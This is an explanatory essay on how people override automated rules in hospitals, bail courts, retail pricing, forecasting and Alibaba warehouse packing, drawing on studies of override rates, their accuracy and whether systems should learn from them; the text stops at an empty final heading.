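# How human overrides change automated rules, and what happens when no one reviews them

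## What an override is and how it can change a rule

Hospitals, banks, courts and warehouses run much of their work on automated rules. A *rule* is any automated instruction, alert, score cut-off or recommendation that a person can follow or set aside. An *override* is a person's decision to act against a rule in one case. Most software that allows overrides also records them, and the records can help show where a rule is wrong, where its users are wrong, or where nobody was paying attention. Overrides change a rule only if a person reads the records and alters the rule, or if someone has built software that does this automatically.

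Take a hospital whose prescribing software warns doctors when they order two blood thinners (anticoagulants) for the same patient, since the two together can cause dangerous bleeding. Over a year the alert appears 1,000 times. In 100 cases the doctor cancels or changes the order. In the other 900 the doctor clicks past the warning and the order stands. The terms then apply as follows:

- The rule is the alert, including the logic that decides when it appears.
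- Each of the 900 clicks is an override.
- The *override record* is the stored entry of one such click: the case, the warning, what the doctor did, who and when, any reason the doctor gave and, where known, the outcome.
- The *override rate* is the number of overrides divided by the number of times the software showed the alert to someone, so 900/1,000, or 90%.
- A *standing exception* is an override made permanent for a whole class of cases. The hospital might tell the software never to show the alert on the cardiac surgery ward. Doctors there stop clicking, and the log stops filling.

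The hospital is invented, but a 90% override rate is ordinary. *Appropriateness of Overridden Alerts in Computerized Physician Order Entry*, a systematic review of 23 studies, gives override rates between 56.3% and 95.6% for drug-interaction alerts. *An Evaluation of Drug-Drug Interaction Alerts Produced by Clinical Decision Support Systems* (Alanazi, alalawi and Aldosari, 2023) reports 6,551 overrides of 7,098 alerts at a hospital in Medina. The closest real match comes from the University Hospitals Leuven in Belgium. *Overall performance of a drug–drug interaction clinical decision support system* (Van De Sijpe, Quintens and colleagues, 2022) reports that over two years, doctors there overrode 92.2% of 19,143 alerts about a newer oral anticoagulant ordered alongside another blood thinner.

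An override in the log doesn't always mean the doctor disagreed with the alert. The reason Leuven's doctors gave most often for this pair was "no concurrent therapy". They were replacing one drug with the other, so the patient would never take both, which is what the alert was meant to prevent. The software still counted an override. *Are We Heeding the Warning Signs?* (Slight, Seger and colleagues, 2013) found something similar in 36 primary care practices around Boston, where the reason chosen most often from the menu was "Will monitor as recommended", meaning the prescriber intended to follow part of the advice.

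The same Boston software also had alerts that nobody could override. For the most dangerous drug combinations, the doctor had to stop one of the drugs before continuing. These hard stops fall outside the definition of a rule above. They generate no overrides, so a badly designed one doesn't show up in the override log.

### What a usable record holds

*Decision support interventions* (2025), a certification document from ONC, the US government's health-IT office, lists the minimum information for feedback on evidence-based decision support: the intervention, the action taken, any feedback from the user, the user, the date and the location. A reviewer who wants to change a rule needs somewhat more information.

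| Field | Entry in the example | What a reviewer loses without it |
|---|---|---|
| Rule and version | Two-anticoagulant alert, March settings | Overrides from before and after a change run together, so nobody can tell whether the change worked |
| Case | Patient, both drugs, doses, start and stop times | Nobody can check whether the drugs overlapped |
| Action | Went ahead, changed the dose, or cancelled | A doctor who closed the pop-up and then cancelled the order looks defiant |
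| Person and role | Surgeon in training | One doctor's habit looks like everyone's judgement |
| Date, time and place | 02:40, orthopaedic ward | A jump after a new guideline, or on a single ward, vanishes into the average |
| Reason | "Switching drugs, no overlap" | A fault in the alert looks the same as a disagreement with it |
| Later action and outcome | Blood test done, no bleeding | Promises count as deeds, and harm stays out of sight |
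| Alerts that people followed | The other 100 | There is no override rate and nothing to compare the 900 with |

Doctors can fill in the reason field without explaining the override. Slight and colleagues examined 496 overrides. In 98 of them, the doctor had picked "other" as the reason, and had typed an explanation in only 18 of those. When the researchers read the patients' notes for the remaining 80, they found a possible reason in 70. Someone with only the log could not have found those reasons.

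Data standards can distinguish overrides that give a reason from those that do not. HL7, which writes standards for exchanging health data, has a message format for reporting back on a recommendation. HL7's *StructureDefinition CDSHooksFeedback* requires the outcome to be either "accepted" or "overridden", and an override reason must contain a coded reason, a comment or both. In *Using OverrideReason / Feedback outside suggestion*, a working discussion of the standard, Vetter (2020) proposed wording that would also let a system report "overridden" with no reason when a user looked at the recommendation and simply dismissed it. These dismissals are worth storing as a separate category because they are weak evidence about the rule, and an analyst who guesses the reasons makes that evidence worse.

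The action taken after an override matters just as much. Slight and colleagues had an expert panel later review overrides and judge which were appropriate for the case. In 121 of the appropriate overrides, the doctor had promised to monitor the patient, but the charts showed that monitoring took place in only 43 (35.5%). A log that ended at the override would have recorded all 121 promises without showing which were kept.

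Even with a complete record, the hospital knows only what happened to the patient who got both drugs, not what would have happened to the same patient on one. This problem, called *selective outcomes*, remains even with better software.

### The changes a record can lead to

The hospital with the 900 overrides can respond in eight ways. Most change the rule, but two leave it unchanged and try to change people's behavior.

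- Correct the logic. The alert checks whether the patient will actually take both drugs at once, instead of whether both orders fall in the same fortnight.
- Narrow who sees it, or when. The warning goes to the ward pharmacist, or appears only when a nurse is about to give the second drug.
- Move the *threshold*, the score at which a rule starts to act or warn. The alert appears for patients with a bleeding-risk score above 5 instead of above 3.
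- Retire the rule. The hospital switches the alert off because a pharmacist already checks every anticoagulant order.
- Retrain a model. If a statistical model produces the alert, engineers fit it again on the 1,000 cases and what became of the patients.
- Write a standing exception. The alert stays silent for patients on the surgeons' written protocol for switching drugs.
- Train the users. Doctors go through ten past cases in which an override ended in a bleed.
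- Leave the rule alone and stop the overrides. A doctor who wants to go ahead must first ring a pharmacist for a password.

The override rate alone isn't enough to choose between these. In Leuven's data, two alerts had similar override rates but needed different repairs. The anticoagulant alert warned about any two interacting drugs within a fixed window of seven days back and seven days forward, whether or not the patient would take them together. Pharmacists reviewed 8,159 overrides of this alert and found that both drugs were actually in use in 88, about 1.1%. The second alert warned about pairs of drugs that lengthen the QTc interval, a measurement on the heart tracing that signals a risk of dangerous rhythms. Doctors overrode 83.6% of those warnings, often because the patient's interval was normal or someone was already monitoring it. A shorter window would do little to prevent overrides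 made for those reasons, because the software needs the patient's QTc measurement. Van De Sijpe and colleagues recommend both repairs but did not test either.

The 88 cases also count against simply retiring the anticoagulant alert, because doctors accepted the pharmacist's advice in every one. In a survey of the hospital's physicians, 56 named this alert as the least useful, but 53 named it as the most useful, even though nearly everyone overrides it. This split fits an alert that has a sound purpose but a bad trigger, though it is suggestive at best because only about one physician in ten answered the survey.

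An override log doesn't contain everything needed to judge an alert, even when the reasons recorded in it are good. *Criteria for assessing high-priority drug-drug interactions for clinical decision support* reports that an expert panel chose five criteria for judging an interaction: severity, probability, clinical implications, patient characteristics and the strength of the evidence. Overrides are mostly evidence about probability and patient characteristics. They provide very little evidence about severity, since a combination that kills one patient in several thousand can produce a long run of harmless overrides. A hospital could reasonably keep an alert for such a combination even if clinicians overrode it 95% of the time.

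Blocking overrides also has limits. *Physicians’ responses to computerized drug interaction alerts with password overrides* describes a hospital where doctors who wanted to override an alert had to contact a pharmacist for a password that changed daily and hear the pharmaceutical reasons for the warning. They still overrode 65.3% of the alerts. The password requirement made careless clicks very unlikely, so the doctors presumably had reasons, good or bad, for most of these overrides.

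### Human review and automatic updating

In a *review*, a person or group examines a set of overrides and decides whether to keep, change or retire the rule. In the example, a pharmacist exports the 900 records, sorts them by reason, and reports to the hospital's drug committee that 700 mention a switch between drugs. The committee shortens the window, and a programmer edits the alert. The pharmacist then checks the next quarter's figures to see whether the edit helped and whether the alert missed any real double prescriptions.

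Checking individual overrides is different from reviewing the rule that prompted them. In Leuven, a daily pharmacist service read doctors' override explanations and wrote to the doctor when something looked unsafe. Over two years it read 14,320 explanations and intervened in 453 cases. This protected patients, but the service dealt with one prescription at a time, and the 14-day window kept producing the same false alarms. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes two kinds of human oversight, which the EU's AI Act requires for high-risk systems. In real-time oversight, someone corrects a single output. In systemic oversight, someone watches many outputs and recalibrates, redesigns or retrains the system. A radiologist can correct outputs all day without triggering systemic oversight, unless a channel connects the two. *Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making*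 (2025), from the EU's data protection supervisor (EDPS), recommends such a channel in the form of feedback loops from audit findings to system updates and operator training.

In an automatic loop, the system changes its rules without anyone meeting to decide on the change. The software might hide any alert that doctors have overridden twenty times in a row, or a model might retrain every night on the day's clicks. *Humans in the Loop* (Crootof, Kaminski and Price, 2023) separates ordinary algorithms from AI at roughly this point. It defines an algorithm as a set of instructions that runs when something triggers it, and AI as algorithms that learned input can modify. Automatic loops and loops with human review can use the same infrastructure. For example, HL7 provides a feedback channel that gives a decision-support service the outcomes of its recommendations, and the service's owner may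 send that data to a committee or feed it directly into an update.

Clinicians override the anticoagulant alert more than 90% of the time, so a program that counts clicks would mute it, even for patients like the 88 in Leuven who really were on two blood thinners. A person who reads the reasons for the overrides would fix the window and keep the alert. But reading them takes staff time, and a committee may take years to change a rule.

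Some arrangements combine human review with automatic changes. Once a Leuven pharmacist has reviewed an override, the software mutes that alert for that patient for 14 days in the pharmacists' own worklist. A standing exception usually has neither a prior review nor an expiry date unless somebody writes them in.

### Three meanings of drift

*Drift* is a growing gap between a rule as written and either the conditions it was written for or what people do. The word covers three processes that need different repairs.

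A rule can become outdated when the practice it was written for changes. For example, a hospital adopts a new protocol under which most surgical patients move from injected to oral blood thinners within a day, and an alert designed for the old protocol now goes off at every discharge. Gaube and colleagues discuss the machine-learning version of this problem, *model drift*, in which a model's performance degrades over time, and give retraining as an example of how a system designer can respond.

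Sometimes exceptions widen until the rule covers little. Suppose the hospital exempts three wards that used to produce 600 of the 1,000 alerts and 580 of the 900 overrides. The alert now appears 400 times a year and doctors override it 320 times, so the override rate falls from 90% to 80%. No doctor behaves differently, and 20 warnings a year that doctors used to heed no longer appear, yet anyone who tracks only the rate will see progress. Reports of the rate also need to include the number of standing exceptions and the number of cases they remove.

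Sometimes working practice departs from the written rule even though neither the rule nor the conditions it applies to have changed. The Boston practices let a doctor proceed on a promise to monitor, and about two thirds of the promises in the reviewed sample were not kept, though a single survey of charts can't show that this gap was growing. EDPS describes a much larger case in Robodebt, the Australian scheme of 2016 to 2019 that matched tax data against welfare claims and issued debt notices. Staff were formally responsible for reviewing the notices, but many processed them without proper review, under targets that rewarded volume. Practice can also depart from the rule when staff make too few overrides. Poland's employment service used an algorithm from 2014 to 2019 to sort job seekers into three categories, and its advisers were allowed to change the result. Some local managers discouraged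 or forbade this, so a low override rate in their offices would not have meant that the advisers agreed with the algorithm.

### Four views of an override

People who study or manage overrides tend to hold one of four views about what an override is.

- A mistake: the rule is usually right and the person usually wrong, so an organisation should make overrides rare.
- A lesson: the person knows something that the rule lacks, so the system should learn from the decision.
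- A fault report: many overrides of one rule point to a defect in its design, which people should find and repair.
- A habit: the click is routine and carries little information about the rule or the case.

They differ first on who tends to be right, and the evidence on this varies greatly by setting. Slight and colleagues' panel judged 158 of 496 overrides inappropriate, in a sample drawn from the 62 clinicians who overrode most often. Leuven's pharmacists saw no need to act on 96.8% of the overrides they reviewed. In the systematic review, the share of drug-interaction overrides judged appropriate ranged from 0% to 95% across studies.

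A second disagreement is over whether the click reflects a judgement at all. If it doesn't, neither a committee nor a learning algorithm can recover a reason from any number of records, because the person never had one. Those who think overrides do carry information disagree about how much a single case holds. On the lesson view, one well-explained override may be enough to learn from, whereas a fault report needs a pattern. They also disagree about whether the rule should be changed by a committee, which can read "no concurrent therapy" and ask about the window, or by software that has counted 900 overrides.

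## The view that most overrides are mistakes and should be limited

Those who regard most overrides as mistakes doubt that people tend to override a rule in the cases it gets wrong. If they are right, committees and software cannot improve the rule by studying its overrides.

Suppose a rule makes a yes-or-no decision and is right in 90 of 100 cases. A clerk overrides 20 of them at random. On average, the rule was right in 18 of those 20, so the clerk spoils 18 decisions and corrects 2, which leaves 74 correct. Overrides raise accuracy only if more than half of them correct errors. Since the rule errs in only one case in ten, the clerk would have to pick out errors at more than five times the rate of random selection.

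Retraining the rule on these overrides can make it worse. If engineers use the clerk's 100 final decisions, 26 of the training examples are wrong instead of 10. Random errors do limited damage in retraining, because with enough cases a model may still pick up the majority pattern. Biased errors do more damage because the model can learn the bias. If the clerk turns down everyone who has no telephone, the retrained rule will tend to turn them down too, in every office that uses it.

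Whether real people override this badly is hard to measure, largely because of selective outcomes.

### Selective outcomes and the bail study

In the United States, a bail judge decides whether a defendant waits for trial at home or in jail. Many courts give the judge a risk score and a recommendation, which the judge may override. Suppose a judge jails ten defendants whom the algorithm would have released. The court's data can't show how many of them would have missed a court date if released. If the judge instead releases ten whom the algorithm would have jailed, the data will show any court dates they miss. Anyone who checks overrides against outcomes can therefore find the cases where the judge was too lenient, but not those where the judge was too harsh.

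Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2023), in *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion*, found a way around this problem. They studied 37,855 cases that 62 judges decided in a large mid-Atlantic city between October 2016 and March 2020. The city's algorithm scored each defendant from 1 to 6 on the risk of failing to appear in court and on the risk of a new arrest, and recommended jail for anyone who scored 6 on the second. Judges overrode 12% of the recommendations to release and 54% of the recommendations to detain, or 18% overall. They usually decided from a written report before a video hearing of less than five minutes, so the researchers could see most of what the judges knew.

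A judge may override simply because she wants to release more people than the algorithm's designers did, without disagreeing about who is risky. To set this aside, the researchers compared each judge with the algorithm at the judge's own release rate. If a judge released 80% of defendants, they asked what would have happened had the court released the 80% with the lowest risk scores. Their measure for judge *j* is

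$$\Delta_j = M_j - M_{s(j)}$$

where $M_j$ is the share of the judge's released defendants who missed court or were arrested again ("misconduct"), and $M_{s(j)}$ is the share who would have done so if the algorithm had released the same proportion. A positive number means that the judge's discretion made the decisions less accurate.

$M_{s(j)}$ is hard to estimate because it includes people whom the judge jailed, and nobody saw how they would have behaved if released. But defendants got whichever judge was on shift, so assignment was close to random among people arrested at the same time and place. Some judges released nearly everyone below a given risk score, and their cases show roughly how that whole group behaves. For each of a range of score cut-offs, the researchers plotted every judge's release rate against the misconduct rate among the people she released, drew a line through the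 points, and extended it to a release rate of 100%. Economists call such a comparison quasi-experimental because chance assigned the cases much as an experimenter would have. Without this comparison, the share of judges who do worse than the algorithm could be anywhere from 0% to 98%, depending on whether one assumes the best or the worst about everyone in jail.

Using this comparison, Angelova and colleagues estimate that 90% of judges did worse than the algorithm, with a margin of error of about 12 percentage points. Judges' discretion raised misconduct by an average of 2.4 percentage points, or 15%. About 69% of judges did worse than if they had released the same number of people at random, with a margin of error of about 28 points. The 90% is a share of judges, not of overrides, and a judge who does worse than the algorithm on average can still make many good overrides.

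The main result holds under several other assumptions. When the researchers weighted each type of misconduct by its cost to society, in case the judges cared mostly about serious crime, 91% of judges underperformed. When they extended the line only as far as the most lenient judge and assumed as little as possible about the remaining defendants, the figure was at least 87%. Angelova and colleagues published the paper in the *Review of Economic Studies* in 2025 with the 90% figure unchanged.

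The judges did worse than a tool that was probably only modestly accurate. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi (2026), in *Man and Machine*, a review of research on AI and judges, report that six common pretrial tools score between 0.64 and 0.73 on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect prediction. They also say there is limited evidence on when judges' overrides improve or worsen decisions, so one city's results shouldn't be generalized to all courts.

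Discretion can also reintroduce bias. Albright, an economist at the Federal Reserve Bank of Minneapolis, found that decision-makers varied in how closely they followed algorithmic recommendations for lenient bail. As a result, the recommendations widened the gap in lenient bail between Black and white defendants with identical risk scores.

### The judges who beat the algorithm

The other 10% of judges did better than the algorithm, with less misconduct among defendants at the same release rate. Their results are the best evidence against the view that overrides are mistakes, and luck doesn't seem to explain them. When Angelova and colleagues split each judge's cases into an earlier and a later half, performance in the first half predicted performance in the second, with a correlation of 0.64 after they adjusted for noise.

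To find out what set the better judges apart, the researchers divided the judges into those with at least a 90% probability of underperforming and everyone else. This is a generous definition of a good judge, since someone with an 85% probability of underperforming would qualify. Even so, the better group lowered misconduct by 1.5 points relative to the algorithm, while the weaker group raised it by 3.5 points.

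The two groups of judges overrode equally often, at the same risk scores and for similar defendants, so a cap on each judge's overrides would have restrained the better judges as well as the worse ones. Years of experience, political affiliation and a law degree made no measurable difference to which group a judge was in, but former police officers were about 25 percentage points less likely to be in the better group. Hiring may be different. Angelova and colleagues cite Hoffman, Kahn and Li (2018), who found that managers with high override rates ended up with worse hires.

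The better judges differed from the weaker ones in how they used information that the algorithm lacked. The researchers built a model that predicted each group's release decisions from the algorithm's inputs, then compared the judges' actual results with how they would have done if they had always decided as the model predicted. The better judges did better than their model, while the weaker judges did worse than theirs, so the extra information the weaker judges used seems to have added mostly noise.

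Some of the noise is visible in the data. Weaker judges were more reluctant than better ones to release people with an out-of-state address or no telephone number, though neither predicted misconduct very well. They were more willing to release people with aggravating factors on file, such as a perceived threat to others, which did predict it. After a hearing in which a defendant had been arrested for a serious violent crime while on release, the weaker judges' release rate in unrelated cases fell by 5.6 percentage points over the next four shifts, while the better judges' rate barely changed. Among the 28 judges who answered a survey, the better ones gave less weight to race and more to mental health, substance abuse and ability to pay.

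Part of the better judges' advantage may come from the conditions they set rather than from better prediction. They were 9.3 points more likely to attach drug and alcohol conditions to a release and 12.8 points more likely to order supervision. If those conditions keep people out of trouble, these judges improved the outcomes of the people they released, and a risk score retrained on their yes-or-no release decisions would not capture that effect.

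Angelova and colleagues suggest giving the algorithm the information that skilled judges use, and regularly telling judges which of the defendants they released went on to offend. Both proposals require someone to study the overrides, so even the study with the strongest evidence against overrides gives a reason to keep records of them.

### Blocked price changes at Zalando

An online shop can block a price change and see what happens to sales, but a court can't test its judges by freeing jailed defendants at random. *Human-Machine Interactions in Pricing* (Huelden, Jascisens and colleagues, 2024) reports two pricing experiments of this kind at Zalando, a European fashion retailer where three of the four researchers worked.

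Zalando's algorithm sets a discount between 0% and 70% for each product in each country, and usually revises it weekly. Managers who specialise in a category, such as men's outdoor sportswear, can override the algorithm's discount. An override can only lower the price, and it applies the same discount in every country. At the time of the study, overrides covered about 7% of daily prices and 15% of revenue.

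The first experiment covered about 32,000 products in 12 countries and lasted 15 days. The researchers sorted products into clusters of likely substitutes and randomly assigned each cluster to one of two groups. Clustering kept a price change on one dress from distorting sales of a similar dress in the other group. The managers' changes went through as usual for half of the clusters, while the company blocked them for the other half without the managers' knowledge.

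Blocking the managers' changes raised prices by 30% and cut sales by 65%, but profit rose by 237%. That percentage is large partly because profit without the block was low. The researchers later split the products into two groups by how well they expected the managers' changes to perform, and one group would have lost money without the block.

The result applies only to overrides that already looked bad. To limit the risk to the business, the researchers ranked the managers' price changes by the difference in predicted profit margin between the human price and the algorithm's price, and included only the bottom half in the experiment. The experiment therefore shows that the company could identify harmful overrides before they took effect, but not that overrides as a whole were harmful.

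The second experiment tested that on about 650,000 products in eight countries for 13 days. This time the company blocked every human price change in the treatment group, however promising it looked. Among products for which managers had proposed a change, blocking raised prices by about 14% and cut revenue by 38%, with no statistically significant change in profit overall. Blocking the better half of the overrides reduced profit, while blocking the worse half seemed to increase it, though that increase was too uncertain to distinguish from zero.

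Selective outcomes are much less of a problem here, because the company saw sales both with and without the override. The experiment's short length is a bigger problem. Category managers often cut prices to clear excess stock, and a coat that doesn't sell in October may need a much deeper discount in January. An experiment of about two weeks includes the extra margin on the coats that sold but not the eventual cost of those that didn't, so its results may overstate the algorithm's advantage.

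### Forecasts and stocking

Overrides of sales forecasts are easier to grade than bail decisions because both the original forecast and the override can be compared with actual sales. If the software predicts that a shop will sell 400 units, a planner changes this to 500, and the shop sells 430, the software was off by 30 units and the planner by 70. This comparison is less reliable when a product sells out, because nobody knows how many more units customers would have bought.

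Fildes, Goodwin and colleagues (2009), in *Effective forecasting and judgmental adjustments*, checked over 60,000 forecasts at four supply-chain companies against what actually happened. Planners' adjustments made the forecasts more accurate on average at three of the companies, which is already a difficulty for the view that most overrides are mistakes. The averages concealed two patterns:

- Larger adjustments tended to improve accuracy more, while small ones often damaged it. A plausible explanation is that planners make a big change when they know of something specific, such as a promotion or a lost customer, and a small one out of a general urge to improve the number.
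- Upward adjustments were much less likely to help than downward ones, and planners more often moved the forecast in the wrong direction when they raised it. The researchers read this as optimism. In an earlier paper, Fildes, Goodwin and colleagues (2006), in *Producing more efficient demand forecasts*, had found that planners used market intelligence about good news far less effectively than intelligence about bad news.

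A company with these patterns could avoid much of the harm from overrides while keeping most of the benefit, without having to judge individual planners, if it ignored small adjustments and asked for evidence before anyone raised a forecast.

Overrides had a less favourable average effect on stocking decisions. Kesavan and Kushwaha (2020), in *Field Experiment on the Profit Implications of Merchants' Discretionary Power to Override*, report an experiment at a retailer of replacement car parts, where merchants could override a data-driven tool. The merchants' overrides reduced profitability by 5.77% on average. They increased profitability for products whose sales were still growing but reduced it for mature and declining products. This makes sense if the tool relies on sales history, because new parts have little of it.

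*Human–Artificial Intelligence Collaboration in Prediction* (Revilla, Saenz and colleagues, 2023) reports another retail experiment, on machine-made demand forecasts for about 1,888 products. Human intervention helped most with long-range forecasts when uncertainty was low, and was least likely to help with short-range forecasts when uncertainty was high. The earlier experiment could suggest the opposite, that people should override when the software is uncertain. The two don't strictly contradict each other, because the earlier one measured profit and this one measured forecast accuracy. But their results make it risky to apply one company's rule of thumb about good overrides at another without testing it.

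### What to restrict, and when

People who hold this view usually recommend some mix of restricting overrides, requiring a reason for each one, and allowing only people with a good record to override. The evidence is stronger for some of these controls than for others.

Restricting overrides by type of case has the best support. Zalando could predict which price changes would do badly, and the forecasting companies could have screened adjustments by size and direction alone. George Mason University's *In an Algorithmic Workplace, How Can Humans Excel?* (2021) similarly suggests, based on the car-parts experiment, that buyers choose which products to carry and the algorithm then allocate the stock among stores. This leaves people the decision on which they have private information and automates the one that is mostly arithmetic.

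General pressure to follow the rule has worked less well. *Algorithmic Recommendations When the Stakes Are High* (Angelova, Dobbie and Yang, 2024) looks at bail judges who faced competitive elections. Just before an election, these judges became much more likely to follow a recommendation to detain a high-risk defendant. More people went to jail, but misconduct hardly changed, and the judges returned to their usual habits soon afterwards.

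Changing the advice judges receive is milder than restricting overrides, and it can still affect their decisions. In *Who decides?*, a Minneapolis Fed article, McKay (2025) reports that adding recommendations to risk predictions changed judges' bail decisions even though the predictions stayed the same. A court that considers its override rate too high could therefore reconsider what it recommends at each score before limiting judges' discretion.

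None of these studies tested a requirement to give reasons. Such a requirement would probably discourage careless overrides, but the weaker bail judges weren't necessarily careless. A judge who thinks that an out-of-state address makes a defendant dangerous can simply give that as the reason. The requirement would help if someone later compared the stated reasons with outcomes and told the judge that the address predicts very little.

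It takes a lot of data to show that someone overrides well, which makes it hard to act on the bail study by allowing only proven overriders. Some banks already track overrides by employee. The bail judges had about 610 cases each on average, and Angelova and colleagues still warn that their estimates are generally too imprecise to identify how well an individual judge performs. They were much more confident in estimating the share of judges who beat the algorithm than in identifying which judges those were. A hospital doctor who overrides a particular alert 30 times a year would provide far less data. An organisation could pool several years of records, or use estimates of individual performance to decide whose overrides to examine first rather than whom to ban from overriding.

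All of this evidence comes from places where the rule could rival a person's judgment, and many rules can't. The Leuven hospital's alert for two blood thinners was a false alarm in nearly all the overrides that pharmacists reviewed. In the clerk example, random overrides did harm because the rule was right nine times in ten. If a warning is wrong nearly every time, even random overrides improve decisions, and limiting them would leave more errors uncorrected. An organisation therefore has to measure a rule's accuracy before it can conclude anything from how often people override it.

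The goal also has to be narrow enough to measure. By law, the bail judges could consider only the risk of misconduct, so it was fair to grade them on that risk. A doctor weighs pain, side effects and what the patient wants, and a study that counted only bleeds would record some sensible overrides as errors. Sentencing has the same problem, because a judge may care about punishment as well as the risk of reoffending.

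The case for limits weakens as people gain access to facts that the software doesn't have. For example, a warehouse packer can see that an item won't fit in the box. The bail judges had few such facts, since they mostly worked from a few pages that also listed the algorithm's inputs. If they had questioned each defendant for half an hour, they might have learned more or might have found more irrelevant details to react to, and the bail data don't show which. An organisation can test whether its own overrides help by blocking a random share of them and comparing the results, as Zalando did, provided this is safe.

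## The view that systems should learn from overrides

People who think systems should learn from overrides want a system to capture what a warehouse packer can see but the software can't detect, so that the next packer gets a better instruction and doesn't need to override it.

Someone can hold this view and still accept that most overrides are mistakes. In the study by Angelova and colleagues, 10% of bail judges beat the algorithm, apparently by using information it lacked. That information is hard to separate from the noise that the other judges added.

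### What an informed person can add

Fogliato and De-Arteaga (2022) studied staff at a child maltreatment hotline who screened calls with the help of an algorithmic tool. Racial and socioeconomic disparities in the staff's decisions were substantially smaller than those the tool would have produced alone. Fogliato and De-Arteaga conclude that human discretion can reduce the risks of algorithmic errors, though smaller disparities don't prove that the staff picked the right calls to follow up. Albright, however, found that discretion widened a racial gap in bail decisions.

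The evidence from retail is also mixed. *Introducing Human Discretion to Predictive Analytics*, a summary of research at a large retailer, reports that managers could improve forecasts by selectively overriding the software when it had little historical data or when conditions were uncertain. The finding about scarce data fits the car-parts experiment, but the finding about uncertainty is harder to reconcile with the results of Revilla and colleagues. Overrides could also do harm when stakeholders pressured the managers or when the managers' incentives were misaligned. Software that learned from all these overrides would pick up the effects of the pressure along with the managers' knowledge.

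One way to reduce this problem is to ask people only for information the software lacks. Suppose the software forecasts sales of 400 coats, and a planner who has heard about a promotion says 500. Her figure combines her knowledge of the promotion with her own guess about everything the software has already taken into account. *Algorithmic Decision-Making Safeguarded by Human Knowledge* (2022) describes a proposal by Ibrahim and colleagues to feed the algorithm her adjustment, here +100, instead of her whole forecast. The algorithm can then learn how much weight to give the adjustment. If sales averaged only 40 coats above the software's forecast after past adjustments of +100, the algorithm would add 40.

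### Packers at Alibaba

In the warehouses of Alibaba, the Chinese online retailer, an algorithm prescribes which items to pack in which box, and in what order, to use as much of each box's volume as possible. *Predicting human discretion to adjust algorithmic prescription* (Sun, Zhang and colleagues, 2022) found that packers departed from these instructions for 5.8% of packages. *Human-AI Interaction in Supply Chain Decision-Making* (Imdahl, 2023), a set of slides that summarises the paper, reports that about three quarters of the switches were to a larger box and that packing took about 50% longer.

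Sun and colleagues distinguish two kinds of deviation:

- In an *information deviation*, the packer knows more than the algorithm and finds a better solution. As *The Best Decisions Are Not the Best Advice* (2022) explains, Alibaba's algorithm ignored whether items could fold or compress, so workers could fit some orders into smaller boxes than it recommended.
- In a *complexity deviation*, the packer can't or doesn't want to carry out the instruction exactly. Eight items may fit in a small box in only one arrangement, and a packer in a hurry takes a bigger box instead of searching for it.

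The remedy for an information deviation is better data. If packers keep squeezing a winter coat into a smaller box, the company can record that the coat compresses, and the algorithm can then prescribe the smaller box to everyone. Better data about the items would do little to prevent a complexity deviation, because the algorithm's solution already works in theory.

The researchers' new algorithm dealt with switches to larger boxes, which are more likely to be complexity deviations. It used machine learning to predict which packages workers were likely to move to a larger box, which the researchers called "targeted packages". The algorithm then prescribed a larger box for these packages from the start, according to Olin Business School's *New algorithm predicts and adjusts to human decision-making* (2020).

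The researchers tested the algorithm from 27 August to 9 September 2018, in an experiment with 757 workers and 782,360 packages. They randomly assigned each order to the new algorithm or the original one, so differences between the two sets of packages are unlikely to explain the results.

Among targeted packages, the new algorithm lowered the rate of switching to larger boxes from 29.5% to 23.8% and cut average packing time by 4.5%. The average over all packages must have changed by less, since the algorithm didn't change the instructions for other packages.

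The summary on the website of Northwestern University's Kellogg School, which lists the paper under Van Mieghem, Sun and colleagues (2022), reports that the "deviation probability of workers" fell from 30.1% to 24.5%, whereas the journal's abstract gives 29.5% and 23.8%. The Kellogg figures must also refer to targeted packages, because workers deviated on only about 5.8% of packages overall. Most likely, they count every kind of deviation, while the abstract's figures count only switches to a larger box. The extra 0.6 or 0.7 points would then be other deviations, such as switches to a smaller box. The choice of figures hardly affects the result, since the drop is 5.6 points in the Kellogg summary and 5.7 in the abstract.

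The drop in switching is weaker evidence of improvement than it looks, because an algorithm that prescribed the largest box for every order would eliminate switches to larger boxes while wasting a great deal of cardboard. Packing time is a better measure because prescribing a bigger box doesn't necessarily reduce it.

Packing faster may have used more material. Under the original algorithm, packers did not switch to a larger box for about 70% of the targeted packages. If the new algorithm enlarged the box for every targeted package, most got a bigger box than they needed. Olin Business School acknowledges that the cost of boxes may rise but expects fewer packing delays to save more. Washington University in St. Louis' *Zhang wins Olin Award for research on Alibaba packing time* (2020) puts Alibaba's potential saving at more than $3 million a year, while Olin Business School, which is part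 of the same university, elsewhere puts it at more than $2.6 million. Both figures are projections that predate the paper's publication.

### Changing the advice to suit the people who get it

The experiment supports learning from overrides mostly as a way to predict what packers will do. The new algorithm learned when packers would disregard an instruction and gave them one they were more likely to follow. The experiment gives less support to using overrides to teach software what packers know, such as that coats compress.

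Some invented timings show why this can be sensible. Suppose an order takes 60 seconds to pack if the worker uses the small box as instructed, and 90 seconds if the worker starts with the small box and then switches. If the instruction is to use the larger box from the start, packing takes 65 seconds and nobody switches. When the chance of a switch is *q*, the average time under the small-box instruction is

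$$60(1-q) + 90q = 60 + 30q$$

Telling packers to use the larger box is faster on average when 60 + 30*q* is more than 65, that is, when *q* is above one in six. At the 29.5% switching rate in the experiment's control group, the small-box instruction would take about 69 seconds on average. The small box is still best for a packer who follows the instruction, but at that switching rate, recommending the larger box would save time overall.

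Override records can also help a company decide which cases a person should see at all. Imdahl describes research with Schmidt and Hoberg on planners who changed only 3.5% of a system's recommended orders, in a setting where planners may have to review every one. The researchers predicted the probability *q* that a planner would improve a given order. Let *p* be the value of an improvement, *s* the average loss when the planner looks at an order and fails to improve it, and *c* the cost of the planner's time. It pays to show the planner the order if

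$$qp - (1-q)s - c > 0, \quad \text{or} \quad q > \frac{s+c}{p+s}$$

If an improvement is worth $100, a failure costs $1 on average and the planner's time costs $2, the company should show a planner any order with more than about a 3% chance of improvement. In the researchers' results, this method automated more than 70% of orders. Planners adjusted 5.9% of the rest, which were the orders that seemed most likely to benefit from human attention, and only 47% of those adjustments were improvements.

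If a warehouse system learns to recommend somewhat larger boxes because packers prefer them, the warehouse loses little. A hospital that replaced a correct treatment recommendation with an easier one could harm patients, so it needs to find out why clinicians override its system's recommendations before the system learns from those overrides.

### Clinicians' overrides as preferences

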